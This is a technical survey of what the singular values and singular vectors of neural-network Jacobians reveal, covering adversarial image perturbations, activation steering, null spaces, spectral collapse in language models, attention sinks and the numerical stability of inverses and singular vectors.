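Convergence can be extremely slow. With a top singular value of 10 and bottom values of 0.02 and 0.01, the error along the second-last direction is multiplied by 0.999997 at each update, so reducing it to 1% takes about 1.5 million updates. A shorter run removes the more sensitive directions and leaves a random mixture of weak ones. After 1,000 updates, almost nothing remains along a direction with singular value 1, but 90% of the component remains along one with singular value 0.1. The mixture is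 enough to demonstrate that an insensitive direction exists, but not to determine how many there are or where the near-null space ends. To determine those, researchers usually have to compute the full Jacobian.

### Singular vectors as perturbations of pictures

Khrulkov and Oseledets used top singular vectors to study universal adversarial perturbations, which are single faint patterns that change a classifier's answer on most pictures they are added to. They reasoned that a pattern that strongly disturbs an early layer should also disturb the layers after it. To find one pattern for many pictures, they stacked the Jacobians for 64 pictures and looked for the top singular vector of the resulting matrix. If the perturbation and its effect were measured by Euclidean length, this vector would be the top eigenvector of the sum of JᵀJ over the pictures. They instead limited the largest change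 to any single pixel and adapted power iteration to that limit.

They tested the patterns on 50,000 pictures, changing each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best pattern for each network changed the top label on 60% of pictures for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet50. A pattern computed from only 16 pictures changed it on 56% for VGG-19. The top direction of a linear approximation therefore has a large effect on the final answer, even though the Jacobian was computed only up to a hidden layer.

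The results for four layers of the two VGG networks show that the singular value was a poor predictor of the size of this effect.

| Layer from which the pattern comes | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: labels changed | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of block 2 | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, first layer | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, second layer | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
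| Block 3, third layer | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

In both networks the layer with the smallest singular value produced the most effective pattern. Part of the reason may be that the layers' activations differ in scale, so their singular values are not directly comparable. Khrulkov and Oseledets see a rough correspondence between a network's singular values and how easily it is fooled, since ResNet50 has much smaller singular values and was harder to fool. They also say that VGG-19 generally has larger singular values than VGG-16, but VGG-16 has the larger value in all four layers in the table.

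The patterns also transferred between networks. VGG-19's pattern changed 60% of VGG-16's labels and 47% of ResNet50's, in each case more than the network's own pattern did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all three networks rely on edges in their early layers, and that the patterns disrupt this step because they look like dense webs of edges. If so, a top singular vector reflects features common to image classifiers as well as features of the particular network. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) builds on the method to look for sparse patterns that transfer between networks.

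### Do people see what the network responds to?

Berardino and colleagues test the ranking differently, by asking whether people notice the same changes as a network. They treat the network as a model of human vision and assume that its responses carry random noise of equal strength in every direction. Under this assumption, the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how well an observer can detect small changes, equals JᵀJ. The smallest visible change along the i-th right singular vector should then be proportional to 1/sᵢ. If the network is a good model, people should be able to notice a much fainter version of its first right singular vector than of its last.

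Berardino and colleagues computed both extremes, which they call eigen-distortions, using six layers of VGG16 and six photographs. Ten observers saw each original and its distorted version in turn and chose the more distorted one. The threshold was the distortion strength at which an observer was right 75% of the time. The ratio between the thresholds for the two extremes measured how well a layer predicted human vision.

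Early layers matched human perception better than deep ones. The deeper the layer, the more easily observers saw the distortion it was most sensitive to, as they should if the layer matches human vision, but they generally also saw the distortion it was least sensitive to more easily. Deep layers were therefore insensitive to changes that people easily see. Berardino and colleagues suggest that training or the network's design may have caused this, since the sixth layer has fewer outputs than the picture has pixels and must discard some information.

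A second experiment, with 19 observers, compared networks trained to predict how people rate the quality of distorted pictures. On pictures held back from training, the predictions of a general-purpose network with 436,908 parameters had a correlation of 0.86 with the ratings, while those of a 12-parameter model of the early visual pathway had a correlation of 0.82. But the small model was far better at predicting the observers' thresholds for the eigen-distortions. On these thresholds, the general-purpose network did somewhat worse than the early layers of VGG16, which had not been trained on such ratings.

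Models that behave similarly on ordinary examples can thus differ greatly in which directions they are most and least sensitive to. The SVD reveals this difference because it covers all directions instead of a fixed list of distortions. However, the test compares only the most and least sensitive directions. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that it cannot distinguish two models with similar eigen-distortions, even if they differ in all the directions in between.

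### Reading singular vectors as words

Researchers can translate the singular vectors of a language model's Jacobian into words and check whether the words make sense. Golden applies the unembedding to the left singular vectors of the detached Jacobian to find the output words that each one promotes. For each right singular vector, he lists the words whose input embeddings are closest to it in direction.

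For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The top left singular vectors translate into plausible continuations such as "most" and "first". The right ones translate into words from the prompt, including "bridge" and "Marin", and others with no clear connection to it. The same analysis of each layer's output gives intelligible words only in later layers, from about layer 25 in Qwen 3 14B. Earlier layers give fragments of code and unrelated words. The early directions may still be meaningful, because the unembedding is made for the last layer and may decode earlier ones incorrectly.

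Golden also compared the vectors of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B on 100 short phrases. For "To see", the first left singular vector of both models favours common words that could come next, such as "the", "a" and "what". The next vectors carry more specific content. For "The fast car", Qwen's second vector includes Chinese words for speed and motion, and for 38 of the phrases its vectors contain related words from other languages. Golden concludes that the largest direction sets grammar and likely continuations, and that the smaller ones add meaning. The evidence for the claim about the largest direction is weaker, since he counts only 21 phrases in which the two models share this pattern.

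Such word lists depend on the sign of uᵢ, which the SVD does not fix. Reversing both vᵢ and uᵢ gives an equally valid decomposition but reverses the order of the list. For a detached Jacobian with input x, the list for uᵢ applies if vᵢ·x is positive, and the list for −uᵢ applies if it is negative.

The stable ranks close to 1 that Golden found for the first token may help explain his steering test, in which he multiplied an unrelated sentence by the matrix for "The Golden Gate". The test uses the whole matrix rather than a single singular vector. But if the matrix's stable rank is close to 1, the product points roughly along the first left singular vector for almost any input, so the test comes close to adding that vector every time. This would fit the results, in which Llama 3.1 8B placed a trail called the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon and Gemma 3 12B invented a Broadway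 show named after the bridge.

### Adding singular vectors to a model's activations

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs to change what it writes. The vector is usually the difference between the activations for two sets of contrasting prompts, which requires knowing in advance what behaviour to look for. Power steering, a method from 2026, doesn't need contrasting prompts. It uses block power iteration to compute the leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian between an earlier and a later layer, then adds them, one at a time, at the earlier layer.

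Five updates of three passes each are usually enough, which makes about 15 passes per pair of layers if the whole block runs as one batch. This is few enough to try every pair. For one prompt, finding the top 12 vectors for all pairs of layers in Qwen3-8B took about half an hour on eight data-centre GPUs. Beyond roughly the fifth vector, the singular values were nearly equal, so the individual vectors were noisy.

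The clearest result comes from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that was not trained as an assistant. Each test prompt showed examples that gave only the answer, then asked a question such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" The model followed the examples by guessing a number, and was right about 6% of the time. A search over all 378 pairs of layers found a vector, for the pair from layer 7 to layer 25, that made the model work out a and b before multiplying, and accuracy rose to 90%.

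This vector ranked second for its pair of layers. The first-ranked vector did not help, although the later layer was more sensitive to it. The unsteered model's activations on arithmetic prompts suggest why. Their component along the second vector was 3.7 times as large as along random directions, but their component along the first was only about a third as large as along random directions. The model therefore already used the second direction for such problems. A singular value cannot show this, because it measures how strongly later layers would respond to a direction, whether or not activations ever point that way.

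The effect carried over to similar problems. Accuracy rose from 6% to 85% on problems with three variables and from 0% to 71% on two-digit additions in the same format, but fell from 79% to 68% on hard word problems. The steering strength had been tuned for the variable format, which may account for some of the loss. The model already answered 97.5% of plain multiplications correctly, so the gains do not come from learning arithmetic. The vector seems to change how the model approaches one kind of question, which lowers accuracy where the model was already doing well.

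### Linear and nonlinear searches

Power steering is the linear counterpart of an older method, MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors". *Deep causal transcoding* describes MELBO as a search for a vector θ of fixed length that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. MELBO uses gradient ascent on the network itself, so it can exploit curvature that the Jacobian leaves out. For a very short θ, the change is Jθ, so the best direction is the first right singular vector of J.

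The two methods gave comparable results on Qwen3-14B when tested with multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, meaning whether a system accepts correction and shutdown. Vectors from both methods shifted the typical answer but left many individual answers wrong. The two sets of vectors were more similar than expected by chance. At high strengths, both methods often left the model unable to choose an answer, while a vector from contrasting prompts did not. The comparison slightly favors both methods because it used the evaluation questions to pick the best of 12 vectors from each. The best power-steering vector was again well down the ranking, at number 9.

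MELBO's author had earlier tested the first few eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of MELBO's objective. On one prompt, they had no interesting effect on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model at any strength, and the author concluded that the full nonlinear search was necessary. These eigenvectors are the Jacobian's right singular vectors, because for small θ the objective is the squared length of Jθ, whose Hessian is 2JᵀJ. This negative result is compatible with the discovery of the arithmetic vector, which came from a search over hundreds of layer pairs and several vectors for each. A test of a few vectors on one prompt could easily miss such a case.

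### When the true directions are not perpendicular

*Deep causal transcoding*, also by MELBO's author, offers a theoretical reason for expecting less from the SVD. It assumes that the effect of an added vector θ on a later layer is approximately a sum over features:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σ fᵢ(vᵢ·θ) uᵢ.

Each feature detects a direction vᵢ at the earlier layer, applies a function fᵢ and writes the result along a direction uᵢ at the later layer. If all the fᵢ are linear, fitting this model means factoring the Jacobian. The SVD then recovers the true features only if the vᵢ are mutually perpendicular, the uᵢ are mutually perpendicular, and the singular values are distinct.

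Suppose two features detect the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which are not perpendicular, both with strength 1, and write to separate outputs. The Jacobian then has rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with singular values 1.34 and 0.45. Its first right singular vector, (0.95, 0.32), lies midway between the features, and its second, (0.32, −0.95), points along their difference. Neither vector matches a feature, and the second has a smaller singular value even though both features are equally strong. A residual stream with 4,096 coordinates also has room for at most 4,096 perpendicular directions, and many researchers believe that models represent more features than that by letting them overlap.

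*Deep causal transcoding* compares the exact SVD with versions in which the fᵢ are quadratic or exponential. It scores each method by how far its best vector shifts the model's choice between two opposing replies on unseen prompts. The exponential version did best and the exact SVD worst. An approximate Jacobian that keeps only a few random projections of the output did better than the exact one, and it also provides a fast starting point for the nonlinear versions. The paper's explanation is that enforcing strict perpendicularity harms the result.

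The earlier studies it cites had mixed results. In image-generating networks, the top right-singular vectors gave around 32 interpretable directions, but attempts to find features in language models from Jacobians were less successful. Power steering performed well against MELBO, but this does not refute the theory, because a vector needs only a large component along the right feature to be useful for steering, while identifying the feature requires its exact direction.

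### How far a large singular value predicts a change in behaviour

A singular value predicts the effect of a small step, but perturbations that visibly change behaviour are not small, and the ranking of directions can reverse as the step grows. For example, a network with inputs a and b and outputs tanh(10a) and b has singular values of 10 for a and 1 for b at the origin. A step of 0.1 changes the output by 0.76 along a and by 0.1 along b. A step of 5 changes it by 1 along a and by 5 along b, because tanh levels off at 1.

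Real language models can behave more linearly than this. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* studies 19 models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. It adds the Jacobian-lens vector for a chosen word halfway through each model and uses the lens alone to predict how the scores of all other words will shift. In 18 of the 19 models, the steps were large enough to make the chosen word the top prediction for at least 92% of the words tested. The predicted and measured shifts had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.04 or less when the words were shuffled. Linear predictions therefore remain useful even for steps large enough to change a model's top prediction. However, the result covers only vectors chosen for particular words, and rank correlation measures the order of the effects, not their size.

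The power-steering experiments do use singular vectors, but a vector's rank predicted its effect less closely there. Vectors lower in the list sometimes changed the model's next-token probabilities more than the top one. Many vectors also had a strong effect with one sign and little with the other, although to first order both signs change the activations by the same magnitude. Large changes in probabilities were not always interesting, since some vectors changed only the formatting or inserted a nonsensical token before an otherwise normal answer.

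High sensitivity can even make a direction worse for control, because the model may react strongly to it without reacting consistently. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) studies the matrix of second derivatives of a loss that measures how well a steering vector produces the intended behaviour. Small steps along the top eigenvectors of this matrix cause large changes that vary erratically from input to input. Steering along them worked against the intended behaviour in every condition, at rates between 53% and 100%. A direction with no consistent effect would have a rate of about 50%, so the reversal is clear only at the higher rates. These directions made up only 1–5% of the squared length of ordinary steering vectors, and removing them reduced the curvature along the vector by a median factor of 4 while hardly changing its direction. They are not singular vectors of a Jacobian,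 because the matrix also depends on the chosen loss and on the network's curvature.

The top singular vectors are therefore best used as a shortlist. A few dozen of them, from several pairs of layers, take little compute to find and have repeatedly included directions with large effects on behaviour. Their order is weak evidence of which will be useful, so researchers have to test each one by adding it, with both signs and at several strengths, while the model processes prompts that were not used in the search.

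## The least sensitive directions: where null and near-null spaces come from

A small singular value shows only that a tiny perturbation along one direction barely changes the output at one input. This can happen for four reasons, which differ in whether the insensitivity extends to other inputs and larger perturbations.

| Reason for the small value | Example | At other inputs | For larger nudges |
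|---|---|---|---|
| The architecture cancels the direction exactly | A normalisation step subtracts the mean of all coordinates | No effect | No effect |
| The trained network ignores the direction | Training led the network to discard a detail of the background | Little effect | Little effect |
| The network is flat along the direction only near this point | A unit is switched off for this input | Possibly a large effect | Possibly a large effect |
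| The true value is below numerical precision | Rounding errors are larger than the value itself | Unknown | Unknown |

### Normalisation, narrow layers and inactive units

GPT-2 and some other transformers use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and then rescales the result. The vector (1, 2, 6) has mean 3, so subtracting the mean gives (−2, −1, 3). Adding 5 to every coordinate gives (6, 7, 11), which has mean 8 and also becomes (−2, −1, 3). The direction (1, 1, …, 1) is therefore null for every input and every step size. RMSNorm, which Llama uses, does not subtract the mean and has no direction that is null for every input. LayerNorm and RMSNorm also cancel small changes along the input vector itself, but that direction changes with the input.

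This null direction appears in the SVD of the Jacobian to the logits, but not in the SVD of the Jacobian to the final residual stream. A nudge along (1, 1, …, 1) doesn't affect what the layers compute, because their inputs are normalised copies of the residual stream. The nudge stays in the stream itself and reaches the end unchanged, so the gain there is exactly 1. The last LayerNorm then removes it, so the gain at the logits is 0.

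Narrow layers also create null spaces, because a matrix cannot have more non-zero singular values than its smaller dimension. One network in *Neural Expansion* classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits from MNIST and passes each image through layers of 1,024 and 512 units. The Jacobian from the image to the 512-unit layer has 512 non-zero singular values, so 272 of the 784 input directions are null.

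The architecture guarantees at least 272 null directions but does not determine which ones they are. The 1,024-unit layer comes first, and different pictures activate different units in it, so the null space can differ from one picture to the next. If the narrow layer came first, its weights alone would determine these 272 directions, and they would be null for every picture and every step size.

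Width explains only part of the same paper's CIFAR-10 result, where 10 to 15 of 3,072 singular values were clearly above zero. The paper's fully connected CIFAR-10 network has layers of 2,048 and 1,024 units. If the result comes from this network, width accounts for 2,048 of the zeros, and training or the particular image must account for about 1,000 more. The CIFAR-10 result is also less well supported than the MNIST one, because the appendix that the paper cites for it describes only MNIST.

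Inactive units remove directions at particular inputs. The residual units that Rothauge and colleagues studied end with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The Jacobian of such a unit is

J = D (I + J_R),

where J_R is the Jacobian of the correction that the unit adds to its input, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active output and a 0 for each inactive one. Each inactive output turns a row of J into zeros. The passed-through copy I cannot prevent this, because D multiplies it too. In ResNet-110, the deeper of the two networks in the study, the number of zero singular values falls slightly through the first two stages and rises steeply in the third.

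Such directions are null only near the given input. If a ReLU unit receives −0.5, its output and slope are both zero, but raising its input by 0.6 produces an output of 0.1.

### How depth separates the singular values

Depth can produce near-null directions even if no single layer has one. Suppose each of 40 layers multiplies a nudge by 1.1 along one direction and by 0.9 along another. The total gains are 1.1⁴⁰ ≈ 45 and 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015, which differ by a factor of about 3,000.

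This calculation assumes that every layer stretches the same direction. If odd-numbered layers stretched one direction and even-numbered layers the other, both directions would have the same total gain, (1.1 × 0.9)²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, explain why the singular values can spread without the layers being coordinated in advance. They write the Jacobian as a product of one matrix per layer and prove that when the singular values of the later part of the product are far enough apart, that part's left singular vectors line up with those of the whole product. Intuitively, if the later layers stretch one direction far more than any other, almost everything that enters them comes out pointing the same way, whatever the earlier layers did. The effect is already visible in networks with random weights, where the agreement between the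 two sets of vectors (1 is a perfect match) was 0.26 with 2 layers, 0.49 with 10 and 0.84 with 20.

Training then widens the gaps. In a purely linear network with N layers, a singular value s changes at a speed proportional to

s^(2 − 2/N),

multiplied by how much the training loss falls per unit increase in s. With one layer the exponent is 0, so the size of s makes no difference. With ten layers it is 1.8, so if two singular values would reduce the loss equally, one that is ten times as large as the other grows about 63 times as fast.

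Haas and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which separation between the singular values aligns the singular vectors, and alignment increases the separation. Their proof that alignment increases separation requires stronger assumptions, including that singular values change exponentially with depth. They conclude that the loop should arise in any network whose Jacobian is a product of this kind, whatever the training data. If so, a near-null space in a deep network is weak evidence that the network learned to discard particular information, because depth would produce one anyway. However, their training example is a network of 10 layers with 64 units each and a fixed pattern of active units, which is much simpler than a transformer.

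### Measured spectra in language models

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured the spread in the language models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and OLMo 3 7B. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and computed the Jacobian of every layer.

Even single layers were ill-conditioned. In Llama, the condition number was about a million in the first five layers, between 100 and 1,000 in the middle of the network, and between 100,000 and a million towards the end. The largest singular value was fairly stable from the middle onwards, so the later rise came mainly from a sharp drop in the smallest one. A ratio of a million is close to the limit of the single-precision arithmetic used, so the smallest singular values may be mostly rounding error.

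Large singular values are not unusual in single layers either. In *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers*, Vo and Tong computed Jacobians of GPT-2's attention and MLP blocks without the residual connection. The largest singular value was typically between 15 and 45 in layers 2 to 10. The ratio of the second singular value to the first was higher in attention than in MLP blocks, which means that attention's top two directions are closer in strength. This suggests that attention spreads its effect more evenly, although Vo and Tong concluded that it concentrates its effect in fewer directions.

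To measure the effect of depth, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers and computed the effective rank of the product. This measure divides each squared singular value by their sum to get a share pᵢ, and then takes

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

The effective rank is n when n singular values are equal and the rest are zero. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, but the effective rank was 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers. For Gemma, it was 5.9 out of 2,560 over 42 layers, and for the fully trained OLMo, it was about 42 out of 4,096.

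Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive from input to output. Effective rank cannot establish this, because a few very large singular values can outweigh thousands of moderate ones. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 100 and 4,095 singular values of 1 has an effective rank of about 20, although it doesn't shrink any direction. The low effective rank shows that a few directions dominate the output, but not that the others are near-null.

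The computation for Llama and OLMo kept only the top 512 singular directions at each multiplication, so the resulting products could not reveal the near-null space. Fernando and Guitchounts also compare the trained OLMo with an untrained one to show that training causes the collapse. The untrained network's effective rank is 326, nearly eight times that of the trained network. But the cut-off makes any value above 512 impossible, so the true figure for the untrained network may be much higher. The comparison is therefore evidence that training lowers the effective rank, but it does not establish by how much.

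These results are compatible with those of Haas and colleagues, who found separation in networks with random weights. An untrained OLMo layer changes the residual stream very little, so most of its gains are close to 1 and multiplying them across layers has little effect. Training moves the gains away from 1.

The trained collapse also involves more than repeatedly stretching one fixed set of directions. In Llama, the 64 leading output directions of one layer overlap with the 64 leading input directions of the next no more than random directions would. Fernando and Guitchounts altered each layer's Jacobian while keeping its eigenvalues. When they removed the part of the matrix that prevents its eigenvectors from being perpendicular, the effective rank over all layers rose from 7.1 to 45.4. When they replaced that part with random numbers of the same overall size, it rose to 216. The collapse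 therefore depends on structure that training gave each layer beyond its eigenvalues.

Each layer processed the last token's activation alone, so attention could not move information between positions, and the measured spectra leave out every effect of one token on another. Including these effects could change which directions are near-null, because a direction that hardly affects the output at its own position may affect the output at later positions.

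The Jacobian lens includes effects on later tokens, and it also shows a collapse. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens vectors for the whole vocabulary lie close to a small subspace in roughly the first third of the network. At about layer 38 they spread out, and after that they span most of the residual stream. Depth may explain part of this, because more layers follow an early layer than a late one. Averaging over prompts may explain another part, because responses that differ between contexts cancel. Anthropic leaves open whether the early layers really contain little that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to detect it.

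### When a flat direction stops being flat

A larger step along a direction with singular value zero can still change the output. For example, f(x) = x² has slope 0 at x = 0. A step of 0.1 from there changes the output by only 0.01, but a step of 10 changes it by 100.

Language models can behave similarly on a larger scale. Anthropic took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country's name, and replaced the name's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. The share α of the second country rose gradually from 0 to 1. For 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, Anthropic measured where the activation at the mixed token lay on the line between the activations for the two unmixed countries. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly as α rose. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed near one end, then jumped to the other at a threshold.

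Suppose that the activation's position on this line is

1 / (1 + e^(−20(α − 0.5))).

At α = 0, the slope is about 0.0009, so the direction towards the other country looks almost null. At α = 0.5, the slope is 5. Moving from α = 0 to α = 1 changes the position by almost exactly 1, about 1,100 times the change predicted from the slope at α = 0. A near-null direction at an ordinary embedding could therefore determine which country the model represents. Anthropic measured positions along these lines, not singular values, so it is unknown how often this happens in an actual SVD.

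In small image classifiers, many flat directions stay flat for a considerable distance. *Neural Expansion* started from 50 correctly classified digits and moved along each right singular vector until the predicted digit changed. After one pass through the training data, the average distance was about 7 in nearly all directions. After 50 passes, it was about 11.5, having increased along directions with small singular values and decreased along those with large ones. Two images can be at most 56 apart on this scale.

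However, an unchanged label is a weak test of insensitivity, because the hidden representation can change a great deal before the label does. The paper therefore also measured the distance over which the linear approximation predicts the direction of the network's output with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. In the trained network, this distance was about 0.4 along the most sensitive directions and 1.2 along the least sensitive. Beyond this distance, the Jacobian no longer reliably predicts the output, even if the network still assigns the same digit.

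*Neural Expansion* also proves a lower bound on the distance to a change of label along the i-th right singular vector:

(g − δ) / (√c · ‖W‖ · sᵢ).

Here g is the correct class's lead over the next-highest score, c is the number of classes, ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of the final layer, and sᵢ is the singular value for the direction. As sᵢ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit. But δ limits the error of the linear approximation along the path, and the bound applies only as far as that error stays small, so researchers have to measure how far a null direction remains flat on the network itself.

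### Dark directions and attention sinks

A direction can also seem unimportant because the analysis covers only the last step of the computation. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) computed the SVD of the unembedding matrix in Meta's LLaMa2 models. He called the 5% of right singular vectors with the smallest singular values "dark", because signals along them have little direct effect on the logits. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they span 256 of the residual stream's 5,120 dimensions.

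Cancedda found that the dark subspace mainly supports attention sinks, rather than tracking long-range features of a text without disturbing the next-token prediction, as he had suspected it might. Attention weights always sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to contribute. Many heads then put most of their weight on the sink, which is the marker that begins every text. Whatever they copy from it should affect the next word as little as possible.

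In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very large vector into the marker's residual stream, almost entirely within the dark subspace. The vector attracts attention until the last few layers erase it. Cancedda found MLPs that also tend to write dark signals in layer 1 of the 7-billion-parameter model and layers 2 and 8 of the 70-billion-parameter model.

To test whether these signals matter, he filtered bands of singular directions out of the model's activations while it processed 405 English prompts. When he filtered the output of the layer-3 MLP, the prediction loss stayed high until he restored the darkest 5%. In another test, he replaced the filtered components with those from the same position in a different text. This changes every token's activations except the marker's, which are identical in all texts. Restoring the darkest 5% then brought no sudden improvement,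 but it did when he filtered only the marker. The loss therefore comes mainly from damage to the sink, not to dark signals at the other tokens.

The directions just above the dark subspace mattered less. When Cancedda removed the next 25% of directions after layer 12 but kept the darkest 5%, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. A method that discards directions starting with the smallest unembedding singular values would first remove the darkest ones, which carry the attention sink.

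Other tokens that attract a lot of attention also tend to have large dark components from about layer 13 onwards. Their activations are nearly perpendicular to the marker's, so Cancedda could not establish whether they act as additional sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) models the sink's contribution to the attention output as a rank-one matrix, and proves that multiplying each output coordinate by a gate between 0 and 1 cannot make this contribution larger.

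The full Jacobian accounts for attention, but it may still understate the sink direction's importance. After layer 3, the sink vector makes up most of the marker's residual stream, so a small perturbation along it mainly changes the stream's length. Normalisation cancels this change before the next layer processes the stream. The first-order effect on later tokens should therefore be small, even though removing the whole vector seriously damages the model's predictions.

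## Why small singular values make results unstable

Small singular values make results unreliable in three ways. Dividing by them magnifies errors. Values near zero also lie close to one another, so a slight error in the matrix can mix their singular vectors. And rounding, or averaging over too few prompts, can introduce errors larger than the values themselves. Each problem needs its own remedy. Higher numerical precision, for example, reduces rounding error but not the error from averaging over too few prompts.

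### Dividing by a small singular value

Multiplying a nudge by J predicts the output change. Researchers sometimes want the reverse, the nudge d that would produce a chosen output change y. When J has an inverse, the answer is

d = Σ (uᵢ·y / sᵢ) vᵢ.

The formula splits y into components along the left singular vectors uᵢ and divides each component by its singular value sᵢ. Any error in y along uᵢ is also divided by sᵢ.

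The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) has singular values of about 2.005 and 0.005, so its condition number is about 402. Its two inputs have almost the same effect, so it is hard to tell from the output which one changed. The inverse has rows (101, −100) and (−100, 100). An output error of (0, 0.01) therefore changes the recovered input by (−1, 1), which is about 141 times as long as the error.

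An error of this size changes the answer completely. The nudge must be (1, 0) to produce the output change (1, 1), but (0, 1) to produce (1, 1.01), so a 1% difference in one output number moves the whole nudge from the first input to the second. Errors in the matrix have a similar effect. If we had measured the last entry as 1.005 instead of 1.01, the calculation for (1, 1.01) would return (−1, 2).

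These results are exact, so extra decimal places would not help. The output contains very little information about the difference between the two inputs.

Many uses of a Jacobian avoid this instability because they multiply by J or its transpose, never by its inverse. For instance, the input direction that raises the second output fastest is Jᵀ(0, 1) = (1, 1.01). This direction is stable, but moving along it raises the first output almost as much. Raising the second output by 1 without changing the first requires the inverse, which gives an input change of (−100, 100). The vectors of the Jacobian lens have the form Jᵀu, so a small singular value shrinks the contribution of its direction instead of magnifying it.

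Inversion is therefore tempting when the goal is to remove only the effect on one output, and *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tried it in real models. The paper approximates a relation such as "person plays instrument" by a linear map from a model's internal vector for the person to its vector for the instrument. The slope of this map, W, is a Jacobian averaged over a few examples. To make the model associate Miles Davis with the guitar instead of the trumpet, the method subtracts the trumpet vector from the guitar vector, multiplies the difference by an inverse of W and adds the result to the vector for Miles Davis.

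The full inverse did not work, which the paper attributes to noisy small singular values that dominate the inverse and obscure the meaningful ones. A low-rank inverse, which keeps only the largest singular values, worked. With the layer and rank tuned for each relation, edits in the language model GPT-J had an average success score of 0.81.

The paper also varied the rank. Both the edits and the forward predictions of W improved up to rank 256. Beyond that, the edits became less successful while the forward predictions stayed as good. This is consistent with division by small singular values, because a direction with a tiny singular value adds almost nothing to a forward prediction but can dominate the inverse.

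Besides noise, the length of the edits may contribute to the decline. Dividing by small singular values produces long edits, and a Jacobian is accurate only for short ones. For four relations, the paper found that moving from one subject to another changed the model's output between 2.5 and 4.3 times as much as W predicted. Even a perfectly measured W might therefore give poor edits at full rank. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) also uses a low-rank inverse, but it cites the earlier finding as its reason, so it is not independent evidence.

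### When errors mix singular vectors

Singular values themselves are stable. Adding an error matrix to a matrix changes each singular value by at most the largest singular value of the error matrix (Weyl's inequality).

Singular vectors have no such guarantee. The Davis–Kahan theorem, for eigenvectors of symmetric matrices, and Wedin's theorem, for singular vectors of any matrix, limit how far they can turn. In words, the sine of the angle is at most

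error size / gap,

where the gap is the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue or singular value. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) compares this to a signal-to-noise ratio, with the gap as the signal.

The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.99) has right singular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding an error of 0.01 to both zeros changes the singular values to 1.006 and 0.984, each by less than 0.01. But it turns the singular vectors by about 32 degrees, to (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85). If the second singular value is 0.1 instead of 0.99, the same error turns the vectors by only 0.6 degrees.

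In the original theorems, the gap depends partly on the matrix with the error in it. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) gives a version that needs only the gap in the true matrix, but its bound is twice as large. For the matrix with values 1 and 0.1, the bound allows a turn of up to 1.3 degrees, about twice the actual one. For 1 and 0.99, the bound on the sine is 2, which is no restriction because a sine can't exceed 1.

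Yu and colleagues also show that the factor of two is necessary. If a matrix has eigenvalues 3 and 1, an error can lower the first to 1.99 and raise the second to 2. The top eigenvector is then perpendicular to the true one, although the error is barely more than half the gap.

A subspace can be stable even when the singular vectors that span it are not. If we add a third direction with singular value 0.1 to the first example and let the error of 0.01 connect all three directions, the top two vectors still turn by about 32 degrees. But they turn almost entirely within the plane they span, which tilts by only 0.9 degrees. The plane's stability depends on the gap between the second and third singular values, 0.99 and 0.1. A researcher could therefore report with confidence that the network is sensitive to changes in this plane, but should not interpret its two singular vectors separately.

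Singular vectors can mix anywhere in the spectrum. In the power-steering experiments, mixing affected vectors near the top because the singular values were nearly equal from about the fifth onwards. Mixing is hard to avoid at the bottom because singular values below 0.01 are less than 0.01 apart, so an error of 0.01 can mix all of their vectors. The near-null space as a whole may still be well determined if a clear gap separates its singular values from the larger ones.

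The bound from Yu and colleagues for singular vectors of general matrices is especially weak for small singular values, because it depends on the gap between squared singular values. If the largest singular value is 1 and two small ones are 0.02 and 0.01, the squares of the small ones differ by only 0.0003. The bound is then uninformative unless the error is below about 0.00008. Wedin's theorem gives a tighter bound here because it uses the unsquared gap of 0.01.

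All of these bounds describe the worst case, and random errors usually have smaller effects. Suppose every entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains an independent random error of typical size e. The whole error matrix has size about 128e, but the part that mixes any given pair of singular vectors is only about e. *Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (2013) proves that the classical bounds can be improved significantly when the noise is random and the true matrix has low rank. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) obtains a better bound for errors that are uncorrelated with the matrix. It is unclear how much this helps with Jacobians, because responses to different prompts may well vary most along the directions to which the network is most sensitive, which would make the error correlated with the matrix.

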